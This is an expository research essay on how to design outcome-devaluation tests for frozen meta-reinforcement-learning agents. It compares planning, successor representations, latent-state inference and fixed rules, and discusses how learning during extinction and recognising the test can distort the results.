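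Latent-state inference can change behaviour without predicting which token each lever will give. Suppose the left lever gave mostly red throughout training, and red tokens were worthless in half of the training episodes. The network could then learn two policies, "press left" and "press right", and use the tokens only to decide which one applies. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024) gives an everyday example. People behave differently at weekends because they know what day it is and already know what to do on that day, without having to relearn the value of going to work every Saturday morning.

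If rewards are unreliable, such an agent has to weigh the evidence. Suppose a red token brings a reward nine times in ten when red is good and one time in ten when red is bad. An agent that starts with even odds will consider "bad" nine times as likely as "good" after one unrewarded red token, and 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 times as likely after three. It then presses right without calculating 0.08 or 0.72.

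A learned cue-to-action rule, such as "red shown with zero, so press right", is simpler still. The agent only has to remember the last red token it saw. If it sees three unrewarded red tokens and then a rewarded one, it goes back to the left lever. After the same four tokens, the agent that weighs the evidence still has odds of 729 / 9 = 81 to 1 in favour of "bad", so it presses right.

Other computations may exist, since *From Memories to Maps* (2025) found that a transformer's in-context strategy fitted neither of the standard descriptions, which are stored values and planning with a model.

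### Changes that separate the four

The four computations differ in which changes they can handle beyond the one the agent was trained for. To make definite predictions, we assume that in training red was the only token that ever became worthless, that it always lost all its value, and that the left lever was always the one that mostly gave red.

One way to tell an outcome model from a successor representation is to swap the tokens between the levers without letting the agent press either lever. To make this possible, each lever opens a box, and at first the left box holds mostly red tokens and the right box mostly blue ones. In place of the usual exposure phase, the agent watches the boxes open with no levers present and sees that their contents have been exchanged. Both tokens keep their original worth. An agent with an outcome model can combine "the left lever opens the left box" with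 "the left box now holds mostly blue", which gives the left lever a value of 0.82 and the right lever 0.98, so it switches to the right lever. An agent with a successor representation keeps pressing left, because it learned M(left, red) = 0.9 from whole sequences that began with a press and has seen no such sequence since the exchange.

Reducing the worth of red only partly is also informative. With an outcome model or a successor representation, the difference between the levers is

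V(left) − V(right) = 0.8 × (u(red) − u(blue))

so the agent should switch only if red becomes worth less than blue. If red falls to 0.9, the left lever is worth 0.89 and the right lever 0.81, and the agent should stay with the left. If red falls to 0.7, the values are 0.71 and 0.79, and it should switch. A rule that responds only to a zero is triggered in neither case. An agent that knows only two kinds of episode, with red worth 1 or 0, will probably take 0.7 for the ordinary kind, since 0.7 is closer to 1. The tester needs many runs to see this, because with β at 5 the probability of pressing left is 60% in one case and 40% in the other.

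The tester can also use a token that never lost its worth in training. If the left lever gives green tokens instead of red, and green becomes worthless, a rule about red does not help. The tester can instead add a lever in the learning phase that always gives a blue token. This lever is worth 0.8, which makes it the worst of the three before red is devalued and the best afterwards. An agent with an outcome model should then choose the new lever over the right one, whereas an agent that learned "press right" will press the right lever. For a softmax agent with β = 5, the probability of choosing the new lever rises from 22% to 59%.

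The table shows which lever each agent should favour.

| Change | Cached value | Outcome model | Successor representation | Latent-state inference | Cue-to-action rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red falls from 1 to 0 | left | right | right | right | right |
| Boxes exchange contents, tokens keep their worth | left | right | left | left | left |
| Red falls to 0.9 | left | left | left | left | left |
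| Red falls to 0.7 | left | right | right | left | left |
| Green replaces red, then falls from 1 to 0 | left | right | right | left | left |
| Red falls to 0, with a new lever for blue | left | new lever | new lever | right | right |

Broader training would change the last two columns. If every colour had sometimes been worthless in training and the levers had varied, the agent might have learned a general rule such as "avoid the lever that gave the colour now shown with zero". It would then pass the test with green tokens. To follow this rule, the agent must represent which lever gave which colour, so it has an outcome representation even if it never calculates a value. If the rule responds to any loss of worth, the agent will also wrongly avoid the left lever when red falls only to 0.9.

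### Changed rewards and changed connections in people

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) used a task very like the exchange of boxes to test whether people rely on stored predictions. In their first experiment, 58 participants played twenty short games. In each game, they watched sequences of three images that ended in different rewards, and said which starting image they thought led to the larger reward. They then saw the sequences only from the middle image onwards. In some games, the final images had exchanged rewards. In others, the rewards stayed the same, but each middle image now led to the other final image. In control games, nothing changed. Finally, the participants chose between the starting images again.

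Swapping the rewards changes the value of the starting images as much as swapping the connections does. Someone with an outcome model should therefore adjust equally to both, while someone with cached values should adjust to neither, because the starting images never appeared in the second phase. Only someone with a successor representation should adjust to the new rewards but not to the new connections.

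The participants adjusted more to new rewards than to new connections, but even with new connections they changed their minds far more than in the control games. They also took longer to answer after the connections changed. No single computation in the table accounts for these results. Momennejad and colleagues explain them as a mixture, in which people use stored predictions and partly correct them by working through the steps again. They add that people might instead update the stored predictions by replaying the sequences in memory between phases.

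Two findings count against the idea that new connections are harder to learn than new rewards. Participants needed no more practice to learn one kind of change than the other. In a second experiment, in which people moved through the rooms of a castle, they again adjusted less to new connections.

The castle experiment also included a change in rewards that a successor representation should not handle correctly. Its stored predictions are correct only if the agent keeps making the same choices later in the sequence. Suppose the left box has two drawers, one with a red token worth 1 and one with a green token worth 0.5, and the agent has always opened the red drawer. Its stored prediction for the left lever is one red token and no green ones. If green rises to 3, that prediction still gives the left lever a value of 1. An agent that works through the steps would give it a value of 3, because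 it could press left and then take the green token.

An ordinary devaluation test changes only the reward, so an agent that passes it may be using either an outcome model or a successor representation. To find out which, the tester also has to change a transition between states.

### Sophisticated habits

The idea that a fixed rule can produce behaviour that looks like planning comes from work on the two-step task, which researchers often use in place of devaluation. On each trial, a participant chooses action A or action B. Action A usually leads to state a and occasionally to state b, and action B does the reverse. Each state gives a reward with a probability that changes over time.

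The informative trials are those on which A unexpectedly leads to b and the participant is rewarded there. The reward makes A more attractive to a participant using cached values, but one using a model should switch to B, because B usually leads to b. Researchers have therefore taken this switch as a sign of planning.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated agents that switch in the same way without planning. In their simplified task, actions A and B led to their usual states, a and b respectively, 80% of the time. One state gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and the two exchanged probabilities every 50 trials. One agent used the state it had reached on the previous trial, and whether it was rewarded there, as a cue. From reward alone, it learned to choose A after a reward in a or no reward in b, and B after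 a reward in b or no reward in a. When the better state changed, the agent's choices changed too, but its stored values did not.

A second agent used Bayes' rule to estimate which state was currently better, allowing for a small chance on each trial that this had changed. It had a fixed response to each conclusion. Its choices closely resembled those of an agent with a model, but neither agent predicted where an action would lead.

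Akam and colleagues describe such strategies as more sophisticated than ordinary habits because an abstract condition of the world can trigger the response. For example, a commuter who once planned a route to work may now only check whether it is rush hour and take the route that has worked best at that time. This is like a habit because the commuter no longer compares the routes.

Like a frozen network, these agents adapt to new rewards without changing what they learned in training. Ordinary training is unlikely to rule such strategies out. In the simplified task, the best agents with a model earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the best ones with cached values on 59.4%, so an agent could earn more by going beyond cached values. But the agent that inferred the better state earned about as much as the one with a model, so training that selects only for reward would not favour the outcome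 model. In the original two-step task, agents with cached values and agents with a model both earned a reward on about 56% of trials.

Akam and colleagues could tell the strategies apart in simulations of 100,000 trials per agent. The agent that used the last trial as a cue was easy to identify, because earlier trials had no effect on its choices. They could distinguish the agent that inferred the better state from the one with a model only by fitting both to the data and comparing the fits. They warn that this will be harder with real subjects, who complete fewer trials and may mix strategies.

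Blanco-Pozo and colleagues then had the same difficulty with mice. Eighteen mice completed 181,323 trials of a similar task, but their choices did not show whether they were planning or inferring a hidden state. The researchers could distinguish the two by recording dopamine, a brain chemical that responds to unexpectedly good or bad events. A standard planner learns the value of each state separately, so a reward in one state does not change its estimate of the other. A mouse that knows only one state is good at a time should lower its estimate of the other state after that reward, and the dopamine signals followed this pattern. Researchers can look for similar evidence in a trained network's activations.

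Another solution, suggested by Akam and colleagues, is to change which action leads where. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a two-step task in which the usual and unusual connections occasionally trade places, so a reward in state a no longer always favours action A. The equivalent for the levers is to pair levers and tokens at random in every training episode. When red is worthless, the agent should then press right if the left lever gives red, and left if the left lever gives blue. When blue is worthless, the answers are reversed. The agent has to combine the pairing with the worthless colour, because neither is enough on its own to determine the correct lever.

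Random pairing makes a fixed rule harder to learn, but not impossible. With two levers and two colours, there are only four combinations of pairing and worthless colour, and a network could learn a separate response to each. With five levers and five colours, there are 600 combinations (120 pairings, each with five colours that could be worthless). Training on some of these and testing on others would be a much stronger test, because an agent that succeeds on combinations it has never seen is unlikely to be recalling a response to each one.

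### What a switch establishes

People who respond more to devaluation also tend to show stronger signs of planning in the two-step task. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, had 90 participants play a two-step game for gold and silver coins. Each choice cost 1 cent and each coin was worth 25 cents. After 200 trials, the participants learned that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour would earn them nothing. They then made 20 more choices without seeing the results. Participants who cut back more on choices for the worthless coins had tended to show stronger signs of planning in the first 200 trials. Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014), in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, found a similar relation with chocolate milk and tomato juice, but they tested only 18 men and excluded four of them from the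 devaluation task.

This agreement shows that the two tests measure something in common, but it need not be an outcome model, because a successor representation can pass both. Sophisticated habits can pass them too, although Akam and colleagues think these are an unlikely explanation for most results in people. Such habits take long experience to form, whereas people usually complete only about 200 trials, and the experimenter tells them how the task works. A frozen agent, by contrast, may have trained on thousands of episodes with the same structure, many of which may have included worthless tokens. The same switch is therefore weaker evidence of an outcome model in a frozen agent than in a person who has just learned the task.

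A switch on the first choice shows that cached values alone did not control the agent's behaviour. If the agent also responds correctly to unfamiliar tokens and new levers, it probably has an outcome representation. If it responds correctly to an exchange of boxes as well, it can probably connect separate steps.

Even then, the outcome model may have only a small part in the decision. Friedel and colleagues, like many others, describe choices as a weighted mixture:

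V(a) = ω × V_model(a) + (1 − ω) × V_cached(a)

In the lever example, the preference reverses when ω exceeds 0.2. Even an agent that relies on cached values for three quarters of its decision would favour the right lever after red becomes worthless.

### A planner that keeps pressing

An agent that keeps pressing the left lever may still have an outcome model and be using it. In *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023) simulated an agent that chose every action by planning and had no cached values. In some conditions, it still pressed a lever for food that had made it ill.

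The agent assumes that different situations can follow different rules, and it must infer which one it is in. Eating a pellet leads to pleasure in one situation and illness in another. After each trial, the agent uses Bayes' rule to infer whether the trial belongs to a known situation or a new one, based on the surroundings, whether a lever is present, and what follows each action. It then updates only its model of that situation. If it assigns the illness to a separate situation, the model it uses at the lever still predicts a pleasant pellet, so the agent plans correctly from that model and presses the lever.

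Garrett and colleagues gave the agent 30 trials with the lever, then 15 trials in which eating a pellet led to illness. The agent later pressed the lever less than a control agent that had also been ill, but not from the pellets. This difference appeared only when the illness had occurred in the same surroundings as the lever. Rats had shown the same pattern in an earlier experiment.

Longer training had a similar effect, even when the surroundings stayed the same. After 60 trials with the lever instead of 30, devaluation no longer reduced pressing significantly. This would usually count as a habit in an animal. In the simulation, the long run of pleasant pellets made the first illness more surprising, so the agent was more likely to treat it as belonging to a new situation.

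The consumption test did not reveal the problem. In every condition, the agent refused the pellets when it could eat them freely, as the rats had. The test resembled the illness trials, with pellets available and no lever, so the agent applied what it had learned in them. An experimenter would have concluded that the devaluation had worked and that the pressing was a habit.

The same could happen to a frozen agent that sees worthless red tokens only when no levers are present. Let p be the probability it assigns to red also being worthless when the levers are there. Its values are then

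V(left) = 0.98 − 0.9p

V(right) = 0.82 − 0.1p

and it keeps preferring the left lever as long as p is below 0.2. These are exactly the values of the weighted mixture above, with p in place of ω. An agent that gives its outcome model a weight of 0.1, and an agent that plans every choice but sees only a 10% chance that the news applies, both value the levers at 0.89 and 0.81. No number of first choices between these two levers could tell them apart.

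Garrett and colleagues don't claim that this explains every apparent habit. They think it fits devaluation by illness better than by satiety, because a rat that has eaten its fill is still full when it reaches the lever, and its fullness is a clue to which situation it is in. The model also doesn't easily explain why some animals keep pressing after the lever stops affecting whether food arrives. An agent that noticed this change and inferred a new situation would have no reason to expect food from the lever there, so it should press less.

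### Other reasons to persist

An agent may also keep pressing the left lever because it values red tokens for themselves. Showing it in the exposure phase that they now earn zero points then leaves u(red) high. The agent may correctly predict that the lever gives red tokens and press it for that reason, and a single test can't distinguish this from habit.

After red has become worthless, the tester can exchange the boxes and show the agent that the right box now holds mostly red. An agent that wants red tokens for their own sake, and can connect the steps, should switch to the right lever, while one that presses left out of habit should keep pressing left. The tester can also offer both tokens freely, as in a consumption test. A persistent preference for red would suggest that the agent still values it.

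People can have reasons to pursue an outcome that the experimenter considers worthless. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that some participants in earlier experiments kept earning snacks they no longer wanted because they thought a higher total would count as better performance, or because pressing a key was less boring than doing nothing. In their own experiment with money, participants who had misunderstood the devaluation instructions were more likely to appear to act out of habit.

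A language-model agent could misread an announcement in the same way, or read it correctly and doubt that it is true. An agent that learns from rewards alone may never have registered the zero, or may have attributed it to chance. In each case, u(red) is still close to 1 when the agent chooses, so an agent using an outcome model will choose the left lever. It has failed to learn that the outcome is now worthless, and the test doesn't show whether it knows what the lever produces.

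Gillan and colleagues also point out that, even when the devaluation has worked, an agent that persists may have a strong habit, a weak outcome model, or both. Their participants made 200 choices before any coin lost its value, and these offered some evidence on which explanation was right. In those choices, the people who later kept choosing the worthless coins had shown fewer signs of planning than the others, but no more signs of learning from cached values. Their persistence therefore seems to have come from weak planning rather than unusually strong habits, a distinction that devaluation alone could not have shown.

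## Why learning in context weakens the extinction condition

Experimenters withhold the outcome in a devaluation test so that an animal can't learn during the test what its actions now bring. Freezing an agent's weights seems to be an even stronger safeguard, because the weights can't change during the test the way a rat's brain does while it presses the levers.

However, the inner loop keeps running in the network's activations. It lets the agent learn in the exposure phase that red tokens are worthless, and in the test phase that the levers have stopped producing tokens. Because both depend on the inner loop, a tester can't switch off one and keep the other.

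Run and Ding give a formula for what an ideal agent of this kind would believe after each step:

b(ξ) ∝ p(ξ) × product over all steps in the context of p_ξ(o′, r | o, a)

Here ξ is one possible version of the task, such as one in which the left lever is broken, and p(ξ) is the probability the agent initially gave that version. Each factor is the probability, in that version, of the next observation o′ and the reward r, given the observation o and the action a. A press that produces nothing contributes a factor like any other step, so it changes the belief unless an empty press was equally likely in every version of the task. A trained network may not store such a belief, but Run and Ding argue that it needs some computation with the same effect to adapt.

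An extinction test can give the agent information in at least three ways. The agent can learn, press by press, that a lever no longer produces tokens. It can take the missing tokens as evidence that a different task has begun. And if it trained on episodes with the same phases, it can recognise the test before pressing a lever.

### How soon a lever seems dead

Suppose the left lever gives a red token half the time and the right lever gives a blue token half the time. Otherwise they give nothing. The agent starts the test with a 5% belief that any given lever is dead, meaning that it will never produce another token. A dead lever always gives nothing, while a working one does so half the time, so each empty press doubles the odds:

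odds that the lever is dead after k empty presses = (0.05 / 0.95) × 2^k

The belief rises from 5% to about 10% after one empty press, 30% after three and 63% after five.

If a working lever gives a token with probability p, each press without a token multiplies the odds that the lever is dead by 1 / (1 − p). A lever that always gave a token will seem dead after one empty press. If it gave one token in two presses, the agent needs five empty presses before the odds favor a dead lever. At one token in twenty presses, the rate Fresno and colleagues used at the end of their rats' training, it needs 58.

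Similarly, according to *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, animals stop responding to a signal more slowly if the outcome followed it only some of the time in training. One explanation is that extinction is then harder to tell apart from training, where outcomes were also sometimes missing. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* likewise treats extinction as detecting a change in the rate of reward. The occasional rewards that keep an animal pressing for longer therefore also make each unrewarded press weaker evidence that the rate has changed.

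Once red tokens are worthless, the agent expects no reward from the left lever even if the lever works. To detect that the lever has stopped working, it has to notice that the token is missing.

### Which way the error runs

In a test with two levers, an agent that presses both equally out of habit collects the same evidence about each, so it loses interest in both at the same rate. This holds only if the levers used to deliver rewards equally often. Three unrewarded presses raise the agent's belief that a lever has stopped working to 30% if it used to deliver a reward half the time, but to 98% if it used to deliver one nine times in ten. With unequal rates, even a habitual agent could develop a preference during the test.

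An agent that uses an outcome model has a different problem. It prefers the valued lever, so it presses that lever more and sooner learns that it no longer pays. If blue is worth 1 and red is worth 0, the values are

V(right) = 0.5 × (1 − d) × 1

V(left) = 0

where d is the agent's belief that the right lever is dead. The table shows what happens if the agent judges each lever separately, must press one of them at every step, and chooses by the softmax rule with β at 5.

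| Empty presses on the right lever | Belief that it is dead | Chance that the next press is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 91% |
| 1 | 10% | 91% |
| 3 | 30% | 85% |
| 5 | 63% | 72% |
| 7 | 87% | 58% |
| 10 | 98% | 51% |

If the agent learned nothing during the test, its devaluation index would be about 0.83. Because it does learn, it makes about 53 of its 100 presses on the right and 47 on the left, which gives an index of about 0.06. A habitual agent would score close to 0. A tester who counted all 100 presses would probably conclude that both agents were acting out of habit, even though the learning agent chose correctly nine times in ten at the start.

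The preference can even reverse if red keeps some of its value. Suppose its value falls only to 0.2. After seven empty presses on the right lever and none on the left, the right lever is worth 0.065 and the left 0.095. An agent that understands the task perfectly will now favour the left.

With a single lever, learning during the test can cause the opposite error, an apparent devaluation effect where there is none. Suppose an agent can press or wait and has only a cached value for pressing, which is 0.5 when the test begins. If it learns at a rate of 0.3, five unrewarded presses lower that value to 0.08, and it presses much less. The exposure phase had no effect on this agent, but a tester who compared its pressing in the test with its pressing in the learning phase would still see a large drop and might attribute it to the devaluation.

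Experimenters who use one lever therefore need a second test for comparison. In *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*, each mouse took a ten-minute extinction test after an hour with the sucrose that its lever had earned, and another after an hour with ordinary chow. Pressing could decline in both tests, so only the difference between them counted as an effect of devaluation. The experimenters calculated a separate index for extinction. The comparison prevents the false positive, but extinction can still shrink the difference between the tests. A mouse that still wants sucrose presses more, so it has more opportunity to learn that the lever no longer delivers any.

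### Training sets the speed

Wang and colleagues showed in 2018 that the speed of this learning depends on the agent's training. They simulated an experiment in which people had chosen between two arms whose payout probabilities always added up to 1. In stable periods, the same arm stayed better for 100 choices and paid 75% of the time. In volatile periods, the better arm paid 80% of the time, but the arms swapped probabilities every 25 choices. In the original experiment, people learned faster from each result in the volatile periods, which makes sense because older results go out of date sooner.

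The network trained on 40,000 episodes in which the volatility changed from time to time. Wang and colleagues then froze it and ran 400 episodes of 200 choices. They estimated how fast it was learning by fitting the update rule for cached values to its choices in windows of ten. The estimated learning rate was higher in volatile periods, as it had been in people. About 37% of the network's units tracked how volatile the task was.

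These rates far exceed the outer loop's 0.00005, though the comparison is rough because they apply to different quantities. Halving a lever's value would take nearly 14,000 empty presses at a rate of 0.00005, but only two at a rate of 0.3. A tester who knows only that the weights are frozen cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth for the agent being tested.

*Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a frozen transformer can track changing payouts in context at the best rate any method can guarantee. When the total amount of change is bounded, its regret grows only as T^(2/3), where T is the number of choices. However, a given agent may not have learned to do this.

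In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on games where the correct belief was known exactly. In a typical game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and another tool, such as a hammer, does. If the prior probability that the lock has changed is 5%, it should rise to 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The models put 22% and 56% of their probability on the hammer, as the player in their training games had done.

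Reinforcement learning then changed these figures to 10% and 77%. The models had learned to take the better bet, which is the hammer only once the belief passes about 44%. An agent trained this way might therefore barely react to one unrewarded press, then abandon the lever after the next. But when the training games rarely showed a timely switch to the hammer, reinforcement learning often made the switch rarer still. Such an agent would keep pressing an unrewarded lever for longer, so learning during the extinction test would affect the result less.

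Evidence from large language models is mixed. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gave GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek 100 choices between two arms, 200 times in each condition. When both arms were rewarded 25% of the time and the models ran at their least random setting, they switched after only 3% to 9% of unrewarded choices. But failures were common in that condition and the reward rates never changed, so the models had little reason to react to any one failure. The learning rates fitted to the models' choices ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 across the experiment. Ten unrewarded presses would reduce a lever's value by 61% at the lowest of these rates and by 98% at the highest.

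*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found a strong bias in the other direction, toward recent results. On average, its language models made the same choice as a simple recency-based strategy in 78% to 91% of decisions, a much stronger bias than in people. One empty press could determine such a model's next choice. The models in both experiments are now old, and neither experiment included an extinction test, so a tester would have to measure how a current model responds to empty presses.

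### Missing tokens as a sign of a new task

An agent that thinks a lever has stopped working has changed only its belief about that lever. But if it concludes that the task has changed, it may revise everything it has learned in the episode, including what it learned about levers it hasn't touched since.

Another 2018 simulation by Wang and colleagues shows this kind of revision. It was based on an experiment in which one of two targets earned a monkey juice and the other earned nothing, and the two swapped roles from time to time. After a monkey had experienced the swap at one target, its dopamine response to the other changed too, before it had any new experience of that target. The frozen network showed the same effect. Its activity represented which target was currently rewarded, and it changed abruptly after a trial that revealed the swap.

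Language models sometimes do this as well. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) asked people and models to answer "left" or "right" to each of four nonsense words. A correct answer earned $5 or $25 and a wrong one nothing. At unannounced moments, the correct answers to all four words reversed. A learner who treated each word separately would have to get all four wrong, but one who realised that the whole set had reversed could get the other three right after a single mistake.

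Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing this inference if accuracy was above chance on the trial after the first mistake. In the sessions that qualified, people got over 90% of those trials right and the models about 80%. These figures partly reflect how the sessions were selected, so the share of sessions that qualified is more informative. Only 16.2% of sessions qualified for the open-weight models used in their training experiments.

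A model that doesn't reverse its responses may still have registered the change. Zeng and Wang could read which set of rules was in force from the open-weight models' activations just before each new word appeared, with about 90% accuracy even in sessions without the inference. Unchanged behaviour during extinction is therefore poor evidence that an agent hasn't registered that the tokens are missing.

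In a devaluation test, an agent that switches levers after every unrewarded press would leave almost no evidence of whether it is goal-directed. Suppose a goal-directed agent correctly starts with the right lever, gets nothing, switches to the left, gets nothing, and switches back. A habitual agent with the same tendency to switch might start on the left. After ten presses, both have pressed each lever five times, and they differ only in where they began. If the tester scored only the second press, the habitual agent would look goal-directed and the goal-directed agent would look habitual.

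The agent may also have a less dramatic response to the missing tokens, which is to discard what it learned earlier in the episode. Run and Ding define a piece of context as valid if using it leads to better decisions than ignoring it, and point out that old evidence can lose its validity when the task changes. An agent that has learned this may stop relying on the left lever giving red, or on red being worthless, and so have no reason to prefer either lever. This would be a sensible response to a new task, but it removes the knowledge that the test is meant to measure.

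### Recognising the test before the first press

Training can also prepare an agent for the test. Suppose every training episode had a learning phase, an exposure phase without levers, and a test phase without rewards. The return of the levers would then signal that pressing earns no reward. A network that receives the current trial number, as the bandit agents of 2016 did, might not need this signal, because it could learn that pressing is never rewarded after trial 60.

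Training gives such an agent no reason to choose the valued lever in the test, because no choice in that phase ever changed its reward. It might still press that lever because it learned to do so in other phases, or it might press at random. If training did reward the correct choice in the test phase, the agent can instead learn the answer to this particular sequence of phases, using one of the fixed rules that can imitate an outcome model.

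Zeng and Wang also fine-tuned the open-weight models on sequences from the reversal task with different words and orders. The share of sessions in which a model generalised from one mistake rose from 16.2% to 76.1%. Because the words and orders varied, the models must have learned something about how the task works rather than the answers to particular words. Training on many devaluation episodes could plausibly teach a model how the phases of a devaluation test work, although Zeng and Wang did not try this.

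An experienced animal can also detect a hidden change without any feedback on its actions. In *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference*, Schwarcz, Bauer and colleagues (2025) trained thirsty mice to lick a spout once it was ready to give water. Silence meant that the spout was not ready, while a tone could mean that it was ready or could be false. False tones were more common in some blocks of trials than in others, and no cue marked the start of a new block. When false tones are common, the best strategy is to wait through a longer unbroken tone before licking.

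The 17 mice in the main experiment adjusted their waiting on the first trial of a new block, before they had received or missed any water under the new conditions, so they could have learned of the change only from the sounds. A second group of seven mice did not do this reliably in their first five sessions with changing blocks but did in their last five, because they had learned from experience what a change sounds like. Recurrent networks that Schwarcz and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning also adapted on the first trial and earned nearly as much reward as an ideal Bayesian agent.

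Withholding rewards therefore doesn't stop an experienced agent from inferring that conditions have changed. If every task change in training followed a stretch without levers, the agent could treat the exposure phase as the end of the old task and start afresh when the levers return.

### Rats learn during extinction too

Extinction is an imperfect safeguard even in animals. In *The role of serotonin 1B in the representation of outcomes*, rats pressed significantly less as a five-minute test with two levers went on. The effect of devaluation also changed during the test, and this change differed between rats that had earlier received a drug and rats that had not.

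A devaluation effect that is absent at the start of an extinction test can appear later in it. In *Habits as action sequences*, Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014) gave 20 rats long training on a single lever, with about 450 deliveries of sucrose each. They then made half the rats ill after drinking sucrose, and tested all of them for ten minutes with no sucrose. In the first five minutes, the two groups pressed about equally, as expected if pressing were a habit. In the last five minutes, the rats with the aversion pressed significantly less than the others.

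Learning that the lever no longer delivered sucrose can't explain this result on its own, because it had stopped delivering sucrose to both groups. The rats with the aversion must have begun to use what they knew about the sucrose. Dezfouli and colleagues propose that long training had joined pressing the lever and checking for food into a single sequence, which the rats performed without considering the sucrose that came between the two actions. Acting quickly is useful when rewards are frequent. When rewards stop, the rat loses little by slowing down, so it can go back to considering one action at a time. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that the missing sucrose might instead have made the rats think they were in a different situation or that conditions had become less stable.

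People can sometimes take an extinction test without noticing anything missing. In the pedal experiment by de Wit and colleagues, a student who pressed to protect the connected wrist felt no shock, just as they would have if the press had prevented one. Only a student who failed to press could discover that no shock was coming. With tokens, the change is visible every time someone presses a lever that used to deliver them and gets nothing.

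Frozen agents and animals can therefore both learn during the test. They differ in how much preparation they have had, since a meta-RL agent may have gone through tens of thousands of episodes that rewarded it for noticing changes as early as possible.

### Does the test survive?

One can argue that all this makes the test invalid for agents that learn in context. In animal research, extinction is supposed to ensure that a preference for one lever comes from earlier learning. On this view, it can't ensure that for a frozen agent, which never stops learning in context and was selected by its designers for learning quickly. The missing tokens can also hide a real outcome representation, and training on similar episodes can produce a convincing imitation of one.

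This argument doesn't apply to the agent's first choice, which it makes before any press has gone unrewarded. If the levers and colours varied in training, an agent that avoids the left lever on that choice has to combine which token the lever produces with what that token is now worth. It may do this with a successor representation or a learned rule rather than an outcome model, but any devaluation test has that uncertainty, with or without extinction.

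Researchers who test people already rely partly on early choices. Friedel and colleagues compared the first ten choices after devaluation with the last ten of training, and found that participants chose the option linked to the devalued drink less often after devaluation. For an agent like the one in the table, ten choices would be too many. Its second choice would be almost unaffected, since one press that delivers nothing raises the agent's belief that the lever has stopped working only from 5% to 10%. If every press in the learning phase had delivered an outcome, even the second choice would come too late.

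The first choice gives no protection against an agent that recognises the test when the levers return. It is also the choice that an arbitrary preference can affect most. The models that Wang, Ward and Zhang tested almost always chose option X first, before they had any evidence about either option. An agent that always starts with the left lever, whichever token is worthless, would show no effect of devaluation even if it knew exactly what both levers produce.

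Another difficulty is that the first choice measures what controls the agent's behaviour when the test begins, which may be less than the agent knows. Dezfouli and colleagues' rats seemed to act from habit in the first few minutes, but their behaviour in the last few suggested that they knew what the lever produced and cared that it had lost its value. Both descriptions may be right, because an agent can have an outcome representation that doesn't control its first response.

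Later presses are therefore still worth recording, but a preference for the valued lever is more informative than equal pressing. If both levers used to deliver their outcomes equally often, unrewarded presses give an agent no general reason to move towards the valued lever. A preference for it that appears or persists late in the test is still evidence that the agent is using the outcome's value, unless the agent switches levers after every failure. Equal pressing late in the test is much weaker evidence of a habit, because an agent that began with a strong and correct preference would also end up pressing equally.

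## What experiments on meta-reinforcement-learning agents show

No published experiment appears to have made an outcome worthless within an episode and then tested whether a frozen meta-RL agent avoids the action that produces it. The nearest experiments change where reward appears or how likely it is, but not how much it is worth. They are still useful because several examine the network's internal computation as well as its choices.

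### A network that behaves like a planner

In 2018, Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the two-step task, in which action A usually leads to state a and action B to state b. In their version, the two states' reward probabilities always added up to 1. The training procedure was model-free, meaning that it used no description of which action led to which state. It strengthened actions that brought more reward than the network had estimated.

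Wang and colleagues then froze the network. When an action led to the state it rarely leads to and earned a reward there, the network tended to switch to the other action, as a planner would and as rats usually do.

Its prediction errors, the differences between its predictions and what happened, followed the same pattern. In one trained network, the errors of a simulated planner accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's own errors, while the errors of a simulated learner with cached values accounted for almost none.

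A model-free training rule can produce a frozen network that adapts as a planner would. But the network may not be planning, because in simulations by Akam and colleagues, latent-state inference led to choices very similar to those that planning produced.

In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) trained recurrent networks on the same kind of task and compared several explanations of the networks' choices. Planning and latent-state inference both fitted the choices well overall, but only latent-state inference matched the choice probabilities trial by trial. The networks' activity clustered by the state they had reached and whether it had given a reward. With more training, this activity moved closer to what latent-state inference predicts.

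The same events can have different effects under the two explanations. Suppose the better state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. For an agent that infers which state is better, a reward in a multiplies the odds in favour of a by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. An empty visit to b has the same effect, since (1 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.8) is also 4. A standard planner instead keeps a separate value for each state and moves it part of the way towards each result. If it values a at 0.9 and b at 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.3, a reward in a widens the gap between them by 0.03, while an empty visit to b widens it by 0.15.

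*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* uses differences of this kind. For every trial, it plots how strongly a trained meta-RL network preferred one action against how much the trial's result changed that preference. The plot resembled that of an agent with a single Bayesian belief, not a planner's. The match was imperfect because the same preference could be followed by slightly different changes, depending on earlier events. Before training was complete, the network did not match any standard model.

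A network like this would probably pass a simple devaluation test if it could treat the two tokens as its two states. In the learning phase, the evidence from rewarded red and blue tokens would cancel out. In the exposure phase, one unrewarded red token and one rewarded blue token would make "blue is better" 4 × 4 = 16 times as likely as "red is better". The network would then press the lever that gives blue tokens. But it would keep only a single number for which token is better, not what each is worth, so it couldn't distinguish two valuable tokens from two worthless ones.

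The two-step experiments also lack an exposure phase. The network learned about the changing rewards by acting and kept receiving rewards throughout, so its choices could reflect ordinary feedback as well as anything it inferred.

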